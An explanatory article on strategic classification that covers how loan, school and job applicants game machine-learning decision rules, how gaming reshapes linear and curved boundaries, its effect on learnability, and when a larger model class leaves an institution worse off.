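# Complex decision models that applicants can game: the risks, who is harmed, and the case for and against robust design

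## How applicants respond to a decision rule

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies decision rules when the people being judged can react to them. A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as borrowers to accept or reject, and a learned classifier is built from past cases with known outcomes. Lenders, employers, schools and welfare agencies use such models to decide who gets loans, jobs, school places and benefits. Applicants care about these decisions and have some control over the facts used to make them. For example, people open additional credit accounts before asking for a loan, and students retake standardized tests or switch schools to raise their class rank (Podimata, 2025, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*). If enough applicants respond in these ways, a model that was accurate for past applicants can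 become inaccurate.

### The game

The standard model, from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), is a game in which an institution and an applicant move in turn.

An applicant starts with features x, which the model takes as input, and a label y, which is 1 if the applicant is qualified (a borrower who would repay, for example) and 0 otherwise. The institution cannot see y. It moves first by publishing a rule f, which accepts the applicant if f(x) = 1. The applicant reads the rule and may change x to x', at a manipulation cost c(x, x') in money, time or knowledge. The institution then applies f to x', since it sees only x'. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other reacts.

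In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) set the value of acceptance to the applicant at 1 and of rejection at 0. An applicant who changes their features from x to x' ends up with f(x') − c(x, x'), the value of the decision minus the cost of the change. The applicant's *best response*, written Δ(x), is the x' that maximizes this payoff. Applicants who already pass change nothing. Those who fail make the lowest-cost change that would let them pass, provided it costs no more than 1. An applicant's *reach* is the furthest they will move before the cost exceeds the value of acceptance.

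The *effective classifier*, f(Δ(x)), gives the final decision for an applicant who started with features x and then responded to the published rule f. This can differ from f(x), the decision if the applicant had changed nothing. *Strategic accuracy* is the share of applicants for whom f(Δ(x)) equals y, while ordinary accuracy is the share for whom f(x) equals y.

### A loan example

Suppose a lender scores every applicant from 0 to 100, and applicants at 60 or above would repay and the rest would not. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Each extra point costs the applicant 0.1 and doesn't make them more able to repay, so everyone's reach, the most they would raise their score to get a loan, is 10 points.

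The obvious bar is 60, and on the original scores it makes no mistakes. Now let people respond. An applicant at 53 needs seven points, pays 0.7 for them and comes out 0.3 ahead, so this applicant moves. An applicant at 45 would have to pay 1.5 for something worth 1, and stays. The bar at 60 therefore admits everyone from 50 up, and those who started between 50 and 60 will default. (At exactly 50 the cost and the benefit are equal. Hardt and colleagues have such an applicant stay, others let the applicant move, and the choice matters only at that one score.)

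The lender can do better by asking for more than it wants. With the bar at 70, an applicant at 60 can just afford the climb and an applicant at 59 cannot, so the lender admits exactly the people who would repay. If there are equally many applicants at every score, the possible bars compare like this:

| Published bar | Original scores that get in | Strategic accuracy | Creditworthy applicants who pay to pass |
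|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 and up | 90% | None |
| 65 | 55 and up | 95% | Those from 60 to 65, up to 0.5 each |
| 70 | 60 and up | 100% | Those from 60 to 70, up to 1 each |
| 75 | 65 and up | 95% | Those from 65 to 75, up to 1 each; those from 60 to 65 are shut out |

The bar at 60 is a *non-strategic rule*, which the lender chose as if applicants would not respond to it. The bar at 70 is a *strategy-robust rule*, which the lender chose for its accuracy after they respond. The bar at 70 makes no errors, but the quarter of creditworthy applicants who start between 60 and 70 spend on average half the value of the loan on points that make them no better as borrowers.

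Gaming also changes what a score means. Before the lender set the bar at 60, a score of 60 indicated a borrower who would repay. With the bar in place, the lender would see no scores between 50 and 60 and many at exactly 60, and almost all the borrowers at 60 would default.

The arithmetic assumes knowledge that real lenders and applicants often lack. Applicants have to know the rule, but Podimata notes that they seldom know it fully. Researchers took the assumption that they do from older work on Stackelberg games, where the leader announces a strategy at the outset. Milli and colleagues concede that people are unlikely to respond in exactly the optimal way in practice. The lender has to know how far applicants can move, and the example gives everyone the same reach, although some people can manipulate their scores more easily than others. If applicants could move only three points, the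 bar at 70 would wrongly exclude everyone from 60 to 67, a larger error than wrongly admitting those from 57 to 60 with a bar at 60. In this example, a lender that guesses more than twice the true reach does worse than one that ignores gaming.

### Why a straight boundary only shifts

Most real rules use many features. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total reaches the bar. In symbols, the rule accepts an applicant if w·x ≥ b, where w is the list of weights, x is the applicant's list of features and b is the bar. With two features, each applicant is a point on a plane, and a straight line separates the accepted from the rejected.

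Let the cost of a change be the distance that a point travels on the paper. The shortest way to a straight line is at a right angle to it, so all applicants who move go in the same direction. Those who can afford the trip fill a strip along the rejected side of the line, and the strip has the same width everywhere, namely the reach, α. As Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, set out (with the weights scaled so that w has length 1), the effective classifier is then

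w·x ≥ b − α.

The effective rule is the published rule with its boundary shifted by α and its slope unchanged. An institution that wants the effective boundary at b can publish b + α, and the applicants' gaming will shift it back to b. The loan example is the same calculation with a single feature. So if a straight line perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified, an institution that knows the applicants' reach can separate them perfectly even when every applicant games the rule.

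Straight-line distance is an odd measure of an applicant's costs, because it fixes by geometry how changes in one feature trade off against changes in another. The result also holds under a more natural measure. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature its own cost per unit, makes reductions free and restricts the rule to weights that are zero or positive. Suppose a lender awards 1 point per unit of savings and 3 points per unit of credit history, and a unit of savings costs the applicant 0.1 while a unit of credit history costs 0.2. If acceptance is worth 1 to applicants, they will spend at most 1, which would add 10 points through savings or 15 through credit history. Every applicant who responds will therefore work only on credit history and gain at most 15 points, so the lender raises the bar by 15. In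 general, the bar has to rise by the value of acceptance times the largest ratio of weight to unit cost. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, after everyone has responded, the raised rule makes exactly the decisions that the original rule made on the original features.

Gaming need not make a linear rule less accurate if the institution knows how hard it is for applicants to change their features, because it can shift the boundary to offset those changes. This depends on the boundary being straight. With a curved boundary, applicants in different places change their features in different directions, so no single shift can offset all their changes.

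### Gaming and improvement

All of this assumes that y, the outcome the model is meant to predict, stays fixed when applicants change their features. *Gaming* means changing one's features to get a better decision without changing y. *Improvement* means changing one's features by becoming better qualified.

A person can raise their credit score by opening more credit cards, which doesn't make them more likely to repay, or by keeping their spending under control, which may well do so. Similarly, in school admissions, a student can raise their class rank by moving to a weaker school, without learning anything extra, or by studying more and learning more.

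It can be hard to tell from the act alone whether an applicant is improving or gaming the rule. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call an adaptation improvement if it causes a better outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more are improving if the work makes people better engineers, but gaming if good engineers merely happen to enjoy it.

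The lender's best bar depends on which of these applies. If the applicants who climbed from 50 to 60 had become able to repay by doing so, the bar at 60 would have made no mistakes, and raising it to 70 would have shut out people who were about to become good borrowers. Shrivastava and colleagues prove a result for rules with one feature, where a higher value always goes with a better chance of a good outcome and applicants who change their value also change their chance to match. In that case, the most accurate bar is at least as high as the non-strategic one and no higher than the strategy-robust one.

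### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1971 Britain's monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit, partly because the Bank of England had found a stable statistical relationship between the public's demand for money, incomes and interest rates. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down. Goodhart (1984), an economist who had worked on those estimates at the Bank, looked back on the episode in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 paper. The moral, now known as Goodhart's law, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

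The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics at around the same time. In a 1976 paper (reprinted as Campbell, 2011), he argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. In one American schooling experiment, outside contractors whose fees depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the test. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their targets were set by weight and the smallest when they were set by number. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. His law nonetheless covers a harm that Goodhart's leaves out, because the children lost teaching time in addition to the test losing its value.

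Neither law can be used to work out how much accuracy a rule will lose, or what to do about it. That requires a model of how people respond, and an early one came from work on junk email. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) treated the email provider as a leader who commits to a filter, and the senders as followers who see the filter and rewrite their messages at a cost. They thought it too pessimistic to assume, as much of the earlier work had, that an opponent wants to do the filter as much harm as possible, because a fraudster wants profit, and that profit is not simply the provider's loss.

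Hardt and colleagues applied the same order of play to applicants. The two sides' interests overlap more here, because a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Their paper opens with the finding that children from homes with many books do well at school. An admissions office could use this finding until parents heard of it and bought "an attic full of unread books". Hardt and colleagues also set the standard that later work uses to judge a rule, which is the highest accuracy any rule could reach over the whole population when every applicant plays a best response.

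### What ignoring gaming means in practice

An institution can ignore gaming without deciding to, by following the usual procedure. A lender gathers records of past borrowers, fits a model to most of them, tests it on the rest and reports the accuracy. All of these records date from before the rule existed, so none of the borrowers had any reason to try to meet its threshold. If an older rule was in force, the records reflect how people responded to that one. A larger test set drawn from the same records would not help, because it would also contain no one who had responded to the new rule.

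Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the habit to the standard mathematical formulation of machine learning, which assumes that the process generating the data takes no notice of the model's predictions. They drop the assumption and split the error of a newly deployed model into two parts:

error after deployment = error on existing data + change in error caused by the response to the model.

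Accuracy reports usually cover only existing data, so they omit the errors that arise when applicants respond to the rule. The lender with its bar at 60 would report zero error, but applicants' responses would add ten percentage points to the error, and one in five accepted borrowers would default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that such an effect, if ignored, later appears as distribution shift, meaning that new data no longer resemble the training data. Institutions routinely deal with the shift by retraining the model, without asking whether their own rule caused it.

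## Why flexible models lose accuracy when applicants can move

Lenders have reason to go beyond straight-line rules, because a model that can represent interactions between factors often predicts default better. For example, whether a debt is dangerous depends on the borrower's income. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of many simpler models, consistently gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the chance (in percent) that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. Newer ensembles of decision trees have done even better.

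Ensembles and neural networks are *expressive model classes*, families of models that can draw intricate boundaries between accepted and rejected applicants. Their advantage comes from following fine detail in the records of past applicants. When new applicants can change their features, the institution can no longer enforce some of that detail, however much data it has. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld worked out which boundaries can still be enforced.

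### A rule on one feature

Suppose a lender looks at a single feature, applicants with middle values are the good borrowers, and every applicant can change their value by up to 1. The lender publishes a rule that accepts values from 4 to 5. An applicant at 3.2 moves up to 4, an applicant at 5.9 moves down to 5, and the lender accepts both. In effect, the rule accepts everyone from 3 to 6.

If the people from 3 to 6 are the ones who would repay, this is exactly what the lender wants. Publishing a narrower band than the intended one is the same strategy as raising the cutoff in the linear case.

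The trick fails when the intended band is narrow. Suppose only applicants from 4 to 5 would repay. The strictest rule, short of rejecting everyone, accepts a single value, such as 4.5, and everyone from 3.5 to 5.5 can reach it. The effective band is 2 wide, twice the reach, and no published rule can make it narrower. If applicants are spread evenly over that band, half of those the lender accepts will default. The lender can avoid those defaults only by also rejecting some or all of the good borrowers.

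Gaps in a rule shrink for the same reason. If the lender accepts everyone except those from 4 to 5, nobody in the gap is more than half a unit from an edge, so they can all move out of it and be accepted. A gap remains only if it is more than 2 units wide, and it becomes 2 units narrower.

### How a curved boundary changes shape

If applicants have two features and can move a straight-line distance of up to α, the reach, then the effective classifier accepts everyone who starts inside a disc of radius α around some point that the published rule accepts. This only shifts a straight boundary, but it also changes the shape of a curved one, because applicants along the curve move in different directions.

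Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld track individual points on the published boundary and find four possible outcomes. Where the boundary is smooth and bends gently, each point has one counterpart on the effective boundary, a distance α away at a right angle to the curve. This is the typical outcome, and the only one when the boundary is a straight line.

Other points on the boundary stop mattering when applicants can move. Suppose a narrow strip of the rejected region extends into the accepted region. If everyone in the strip can reach the accepted region on one side or the other, the boundary around the strip doesn't affect who gets in. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld call this effect "wipeout".

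A single point can also spread into an arc of radius α on the effective boundary. This happens when the accepted region has a sharp corner that sticks out, because the tip is the nearest accepted point for applicants from a whole range of directions.

Finally, several points on the published boundary can collide, meaning that they correspond to the same point on the effective boundary. For example, an applicant at the mouth of a dent may be exactly α away from the published boundary on both sides. Collisions often leave a sharp kink in the effective boundary, even where the published boundary was smooth.

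For the smooth stretches there is an exact formula. The curvature κ of a boundary at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. It is positive if the boundary curves around accepted applicants, negative if it curves around rejected ones, and zero if the boundary is straight. An accepted disc of radius r grows to radius r + α once applicants respond. Since r = 1/κ, the effective curvature is

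1 / (1/κ + α) = κ / (1 + ακ).

For example, the effective curvature is 2/3 when κ = 2 and α = 1. The table lists more cases for a reach of 1.

| Published boundary | κ | Effective κ | Effective boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted disc of radius 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | Accepted disc of radius 3 |
| Accepted disc of radius 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | Accepted disc of radius 3/2 |
| Sharp outward corner | Unlimited | 1 | Arc of radius 1 |
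| Straight line | 0 | 0 | Straight line, shifted by 1 |
| Rejected disc of radius 2 | −1/2 | −1 | Rejected disc of radius 1 |
| Rejected disc of radius 1/2 | −2 | None | None, since everyone gets in |

Where the published boundary curves around accepted applicants, the effective curvature never exceeds 1/α, however sharp the published curve is. The farther applicants can move, the lower this limit and the blunter the corners. Dents in the accepted region have no such limit. The effective dent gets sharper as the published curvature κ approaches −1/α, becomes a kink at that value and disappears beyond it.

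Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected plain smoothing, but found that gaming smooths the boundary in only one direction. Swapping "accept" and "reject" therefore changes the result. If applicants can move a distance of up to 1, an accepted disc of radius 1 grows to radius 2, while a rejected disc of the same size disappears.

These local changes can alter how the rule's accepted and rejected regions connect. When a narrow band of rejected applicants separates two accepted regions, the band disappears and the regions merge. If the band connected two large rejected areas, those areas are now separate.

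### Boundaries that no published rule can produce

To accept a qualified applicant while rejecting every unqualified one, an institution must accept some set of features that the qualified applicant can reach and no unqualified applicant can. Some effective boundaries are impossible because no such set of features exists.

The simplest case is a small group of qualified people whose features are surrounded by those of unqualified people. If the model accepts features within the group's own range, unqualified people just outside that range can change their features to qualify for acceptance too. If it accepts only features further out, some unqualified people lie between the qualified applicants and the accepted features, so they have less far to move.

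Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that an effective classifier cannot contain any of the following:

- an accepted region small enough to fit inside a ball of radius α;
- a narrow accepted strip, in which everyone is within α of the boundary;
- a boundary that curves around accepted applicants with a curvature above 1/α;
- straight edges that meet at an outward-pointing corner of the accepted region.

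One such feature anywhere on the boundary rules out the whole effective classifier, because no published rule produces it exactly.

Outward corners are common, since any rule with two minimum requirements has one. Suppose applicants would repay if they have at least 60 points for income and at least 60 for payment history, and they can move up to 10 points in straight-line distance. The lender raises both minimums to 70. An applicant with 60 for income and 75 for payment history moves 10 points and gets in, as intended. An applicant with 60 and 60 would have to move about 14 points, and so stays out despite being able to repay. If the lender lowers both minimums to 67, the applicant with 60 and 60 can get in, but so can someone with 58 and 80, who would default. The exact loss of accuracy depends on how the two changes combine. If applicants are limited by the sum of the changes rather than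 by straight-line distance, gaming cuts the corner off along a diagonal instead of rounding it.

When applicants can move, a lender cannot accept only a very small region, which may matter for applicants with unusual records. Among "thin-file" applicants, meaning those with little credit history, a flexible model might identify a few reliable borrowers in a group that mostly defaults, using a combination such as few accounts and very regular deposits. If the others can easily imitate that combination, the lender must either accept many applicants with similar records or reject the reliable borrowers too. This is an inference from the geometry, since Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld did not study particular groups of applicants. It also assumes that the reliable group is small compared with how far applicants can move. If the reliable borrowers differ in something that nobody can alter, such as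 the date of a first account, the lender can use that to tell them apart.

### Limits on the best possible accuracy

A universal approximator is a family of models that can approximate any boundary as closely as desired, provided the model is large enough. Polynomial rules, many kinds of neural networks and gradient boosting machines (a widely used type of ensemble) all have this property. It is a large part of their appeal, because the choice of family then does not limit accuracy.

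Flexible model families lose this property once applicants respond. No published rule from any family has an effective classifier that accepts only a disc of radius 0.9α, or even comes close to doing so. A larger network can add finer detail to the published rule, but the effective classifier cannot contain that detail. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that the common practice of fitting a very large model to every point in the data no longer works as a way to achieve high accuracy.

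The loss can be extreme. Consider an example with one feature, where each qualified applicant has an unqualified neighbour a tiny distance to either side. A flexible enough rule separates the two groups perfectly on the original features. But when people can move, at least one neighbour can follow each qualified applicant to any place that applicant can reach. Every correct acceptance then brings at least one wrong acceptance, so the institution can do no better than reject everyone. Its accuracy is then two thirds, the majority-class rate, because two thirds of applicants are unqualified. The construction works with any number of features. With two, three unqualified neighbours surround each qualified applicant, and the best strategic accuracy is three quarters. These figures overstate how useful the rule is, because a lender that rejects everyone makes no loans.

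A related example shows how the ceiling falls as the reach grows. Place applicants at the whole numbers on a line, with the qualified at odd numbers and the unqualified at even numbers. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that strategic accuracy is then at most

0.5 + 1/⌊2α + 1⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For a reach of 1.5 the bound is 0.5 + 1/4, or 75%. A lender can achieve this by accepting only the values 2, 6, 10 and so on. The applicants at 1, 2 and 3 all end up at 2, so the lender accepts two good borrowers and one bad one, and it correctly rejects the applicant at 4, who is too far from both 2 and 6. For a reach of 2 the bound is 70%, and for a reach of 10 it is about 55%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

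Both examples are built to be difficult, with qualified and unqualified applicants alternating more finely than they probably do in real populations. They show that applicants' ability to move can rule out good decisions even on a dataset that a model could otherwise classify perfectly. How much accuracy an institution loses depends on how finely its qualified and unqualified applicants alternate and how far they can move.

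### What flexibility still gains

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld used artificial data to measure the ceiling on accuracy. They drew 25 qualified and 25 unqualified applicants from two round clouds of points on a plane, with centres between 0 and 5 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. For reaches of 0.5, 1 and 2, they searched for the highest strategic accuracy that any rule could achieve on those 50 applicants, and averaged the results over 20 draws per setting. They kept the samples small because they knew of no fast method for this search.

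Without gaming, an unrestricted rule always classifies the 50 points perfectly. With gaming, the best achievable accuracy fell as the clouds of points moved together, and it fell further when applicants could move farther. But when the clouds overlapped heavily, the best non-linear rule was still much more accurate than the best straight line.

That advantage was measured on the 50 people in the sample. For two round clusters of equal spread and size, a straight line is the best rule for new applicants, so the non-linear rules did better here by fitting chance variation in the sample. The experiment is good evidence that gaming limits how closely any rule can fit a dataset, but it doesn't show that a flexible model would make better decisions about new applicants.

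*Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) tested models on real records from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting whether borrowers will get into financial distress. On the original records, a linear model was right in 59.0% of cases and a neural network in 73.6%. After applicants' simulated responses, the linear model fell to 50.3% and the network to 50.0%, so the network lost its entire lead of almost 15 points. A network trained with gaming in mind reached 54.3%, which suggests that part of the loss came from ignoring the response and was avoidable.

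It is less clear whether flexible models are easier to game. In the same experiment, 61% of the cases could change the network's decision and 49% could change the linear model's. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) then compared the two kinds of model on nine datasets. Simulated applicants gamed the network less often than the linear model on seven of them. On one of the seven, Give Me Some Credit, the figures were now 21% for the network and 25% for the linear model.

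These counts are lower bounds because the search can miss worthwhile changes. It always finds the best response to a linear rule but can get stuck when the boundary is irregular, so the comparison probably makes the network look better than it is. Real applicants face a similar difficulty. The theory assumes that they find the easiest way across the boundary, but Geary and colleagues point out that even a computer generally cannot calculate this exactly for a non-linear model. A complicated rule may therefore be harder to game in practice than the geometry implies. The 2026 experiments also exaggerate gaming in one respect, because they treat every feature as equally easy to change.

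Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld suggest another possible benefit. A flexible model can overfit, which means that it treats accidents of its sample as general patterns, and gaming may blur these out. They did not test this, and the geometry supports it only in part. If a model has a small rejected island around one or two unlucky defaulters, gaming erases the island and the people near it get a fairer decision. But gaming enlarges a small accepted island around one lucky borrower, which lets in more people who should be rejected.

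Gaming can even make a model that is too crude more accurate. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld note that the best accuracy achievable when applicants respond to the model sometimes exceeds the best achievable when they don't. Suppose the lender from the first example, whose good borrowers start at a score of 60, has software that can set the bar only at 50 or 70. With either bar, the lender would misjudge 10% of applicants on their original scores, but with the bar at 70 it makes no mistakes once applicants respond.

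### Complexity and the amount of data needed

Gaming rules out many boundaries, so the remaining ones might be simpler. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld tested this with random polynomial rules on two features, each ranging from −100 to 100. A polynomial's degree roughly measures how much its boundary can twist. They generated rules of degree 1 to 10 by fitting polynomials to randomly placed and randomly labelled points. For seven reaches between 2 and 40, they computed the effective boundary and looked for the lowest-degree polynomial that fitted it well, repeating each setting 100 times.

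When applicants had a short reach, describing the effective boundary took a polynomial of about the same degree as the published one. As the reach grew, it took a higher degree, because collisions produced kinks that low-degree polynomials describe badly. At the longest reaches, simple rules still needed a higher degree, but the degree dropped considerably for complicated rules because their many folds were so close together that wipeout removed much of the boundary.

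The standard measure of complexity for a family of rules is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A family *shatters* a set of applicants if its rules can divide them into accepted and rejected in every possible way. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Score cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can be set to accept or reject any one applicant, but no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two applicants and reject the higher. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

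The VC dimension determines how much data an institution needs. A family of rules is *learnable* if, given enough examples, the institution can be almost sure of finding a rule close to the best one in the family. A family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. When applicants respond to the rule, both learnability and the number of examples depend on the VC dimension of the effective classifiers.

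Gaming leaves the VC dimension of linear rules unchanged, but it can lower or raise that of other families. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show that it can fall from infinity to zero. In their example, each rule accepts everyone except people in tiny spots at chosen points of an infinite grid. Since any selection of spots is allowed, the family can label sets of any size in every possible way. If the spots are smaller than the distance applicants can move, everyone in them can get out. The family then becomes formally learnable, but only because every rule ends up accepting everybody.

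The VC dimension can rise when applicants can move. For example, suppose four rules each accept one disc of radius 0.25, centred at (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and a point just below and to the left of (0, 0). The discs don't overlap, so the VC dimension is 1. If applicants can move up to 0.75, the discs grow to radius 1. For two applicants at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the enlarged disc around (1, 1) contains both, the discs around their own positions contain one each, and the last disc contains neither. The four rules therefore shatter the pair, and the VC dimension is at least 2.

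For most model families in practical use, gaming cannot lower the VC dimension. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove this for any family whose VC dimension is finite without gaming and that still contains each of its rules after the features are stretched or shrunk. Polynomials and most neural networks meet these conditions. The proof takes a set of applicants that the family shatters and spreads them so far apart that moving is not worthwhile for any rejected applicant, so the family shatters them with or without gaming. In the polynomial experiment, the features had fixed limits, so applicants could not be spread out this way, which may help explain why complexity could drop there.

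The remaining question was whether a family's VC dimension could go from finite to infinite. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no example of this, and they conjectured that learnable families stay learnable whenever the cost of a change is a norm (an ordinary measure of distance).

*Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) disproves the conjecture with a family of rules on a single feature. The family's VC dimension is 1 before gaming and infinite after it, for every reach above zero. The example measures applicants' moves by distance along a line, so it falls within the conjecture. Rosenfeld co-wrote both papers.

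A small version of the construction starts with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and has one rule for each selection of them. The rule for {1, 3} accepts only 1.101 and 3.101, and the rule for {1, 2} accepts only 1.110 and 2.110. The digits after the decimal point record the selection, so no two rules accept the same value. That keeps the VC dimension at 1, because shattering two applicants would take at least two rules that accept the same applicant.

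If applicants have a reach of 1/3, the family shatters three people at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. Under the rule for {1, 3}, for example, the first can move to 1.101 and the third to 3.101, but the second can't reach either point. Each of the other rules likewise admits exactly the people in its selection. The same method works for any number of applicants. Filmus and colleagues place infinitely many such families along the line, at every size and scale, to get a single family that fails for every reach.

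No lender would use rules like these, and Filmus and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may look artificial. They also prove that the rules remain learnable in a broad range of realistic cases. This holds whenever both the rules and the limits on movement can be written as formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. Neural networks of a fixed size with the usual components, polynomials of limited degree and decision trees of limited depth can all be written this way. Such formulas cannot repeat a pattern endlessly along a line. The guarantee fails if one adds an operation that can, such as taking the fractional part of a number.

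Gaming may still increase the amount of data required. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the classical upper bound on the VC dimension of rules written as polynomial inequalities is proportional to the number of adjustable parameters k, while the bound that Filmus and colleagues prove for the effective classifiers is proportional to k² times the number of features. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not show that real models need this much more data.

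Learnability also concerns only how close an institution can get to the best rule in its family, and even that rule can be inaccurate. If qualified and unqualified applicants alternate along a line and have a reach of 1.5, a lender could achieve at most 75% accuracy, even with unlimited data.

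## When a larger model gives a worse result

*Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) proves that a wider choice of models can leave an institution worse off, even with unlimited data. This can happen when the institution can't commit to a simpler rule. The limits on what a flexible model can express make flexibility less useful once applicants respond, but they don't make it harmful, because a lender that switches from straight-line rules to neural networks could still publish a straight line.

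### Braess's paradox

Handina and Mazumdar compare their result to a puzzle about roads that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a start to a finish through either A or B. The road from the start to A and the road from B to the finish are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The other two roads are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

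Now the city opens a very fast road from A to B, which lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes a wide road takes. So everyone takes the new route, and each trip takes 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

Closing the new road would save every driver 15 minutes. *D3C* (2020), a paper on learning among self-interested agents, says real cities have seen such effects. For example, New York closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion. The paper adds that it is hard to know when a network will behave this way.

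### The theorem

In Handina and Mazumdar's version, the institution chooses a model θ from a class Θ, and the people it judges choose a response e from a set E. Each side wants to keep its own loss low. The institution's loss, f_l(θ, e), might be its error rate, and the people's loss, f_e(θ, e), might be the effort and money their response takes minus what they gain from it.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which neither side can lower its own loss by changing only its own choice. The drivers with their 80-minute trips are in a Nash equilibrium. For this theorem, a pair of choices is *Pareto optimal* if every other pair that lowers the institution's loss raises the people's loss.

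Suppose the game has a single Nash equilibrium (θ\*, e\*), and it is not Pareto optimal. Then there is a smaller class Θ′, contained in Θ, for which the game has a Nash equilibrium (θ′, e′) with

f_l(θ′, e′) < f_l(θ\*, e\*).

In words, the institution would do better if it gave up some of its own models, even though the people kept all their options.

The proof requires both losses to be smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) in the two choices together. It also assumes strong monotonicity, which guarantees only one equilibrium. That equilibrium must lie strictly inside the range of available models, and people must react to small changes in the model. The proof does not depend on sample size, so overfitting cannot be the cause of the worse result.

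At the equilibrium, the institution has already tuned its model to what people are doing, so moving the model by a small amount δ would raise its loss only in proportion to δ² if nobody reacted. But people do react, and their reaction changes the institution's loss in proportion to δ. A small enough step in the right direction therefore lowers its loss overall. The institution would not stay there, however, because once people had reacted, it could lower its loss further by adjusting the model again. So the proof excludes the models it would switch to.

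*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the same temptation for an institution deciding how much weight to give a score that people can manipulate. In the paper's example, an institution that keeps re-estimating the weight settles at 0.7. It would make better decisions at 0.6, because people have less reason to game a score that counts for less. But if it re-estimated the weight from data gathered at 0.6, it would get about 0.75 and be tempted to raise the weight again.

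A class of models that capped the weight at 0.6 would prevent this, but the benefit may be small. If people's ability to game is unrelated to the quality the institution wants to predict, the squared error under Frankel and Kartik's formulas is about 30% of the variance in that quality for a weight of 0.7, and 27% for 0.6.

### An example with sensitive features

Handina and Mazumdar also give an example about participation, in which some people send random data if a model uses features they object to. Otherwise, everyone reports truthfully.

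To put numbers on this, suppose there are two possible outcomes. On truthful data, a full model that uses the sensitive features errs in 5% of cases and a restricted model without them errs in 10%. No model can beat a coin toss on random data, so if a share s of people send it, the full model's error is

(1 − s) × 5% + s × 50% = 5% + 45s percentage points.

This exceeds 10% once s is above one ninth. (Handina and Mazumdar's general proof uses a cruder bound, which guarantees the reversal only for shares of 20% or more.)

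| Share sending random data | Full model | Restricted model on the same data | Restricted model after people return to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1/9 | 10% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 20% | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| 40% | 23% | 26% | 10% |

The third column shows why the institution keeps using the full model. If a fifth of people send random data, the full model's error on the existing records is four points lower than the smaller model's. Yet dropping the sensitive features would eventually cut the error from 14% to 10%. An institution that has the features will always see a reason to use them, so it may have to stop collecting them.

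The example assumes that people protest by filling in forms at random. A borrower who does this may lose the loan, so it seems more likely where people have little at stake, such as in an app's optional questions. People must also know which features the model uses. The calculation also counts every random submission as a case to predict, so an institution that could spot and discard them would lose less.

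### When extra models cannot hurt

A larger class of models cannot give a worse result if the institution commits to a rule first and correctly anticipates how people will respond. Handina and Mazumdar prove this by noting that the institution can always pick the same model from the larger class that it would have picked from the smaller one. People would respond in the same way and its loss would be the same, so its best choice from the larger class is at least as good. In the participation example, a binding public promise to ignore the sensitive features would bring the error to 10%, even if the institution still held the data.

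In the standard game of strategic classification, the lender publishes its rule before applicants respond. A lender that publishes the best strategy-robust rule in its class therefore never does worse by having more rules to choose from. But a lender that ignores how applicants will respond when it picks a rule may well do worse with a larger class.

Extra models are also harmless when nobody reacts, or when the two sides are pure adversaries. One side's loss is then always the other's gain, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. Lending is different because a lender and a good borrower both benefit from a loan.

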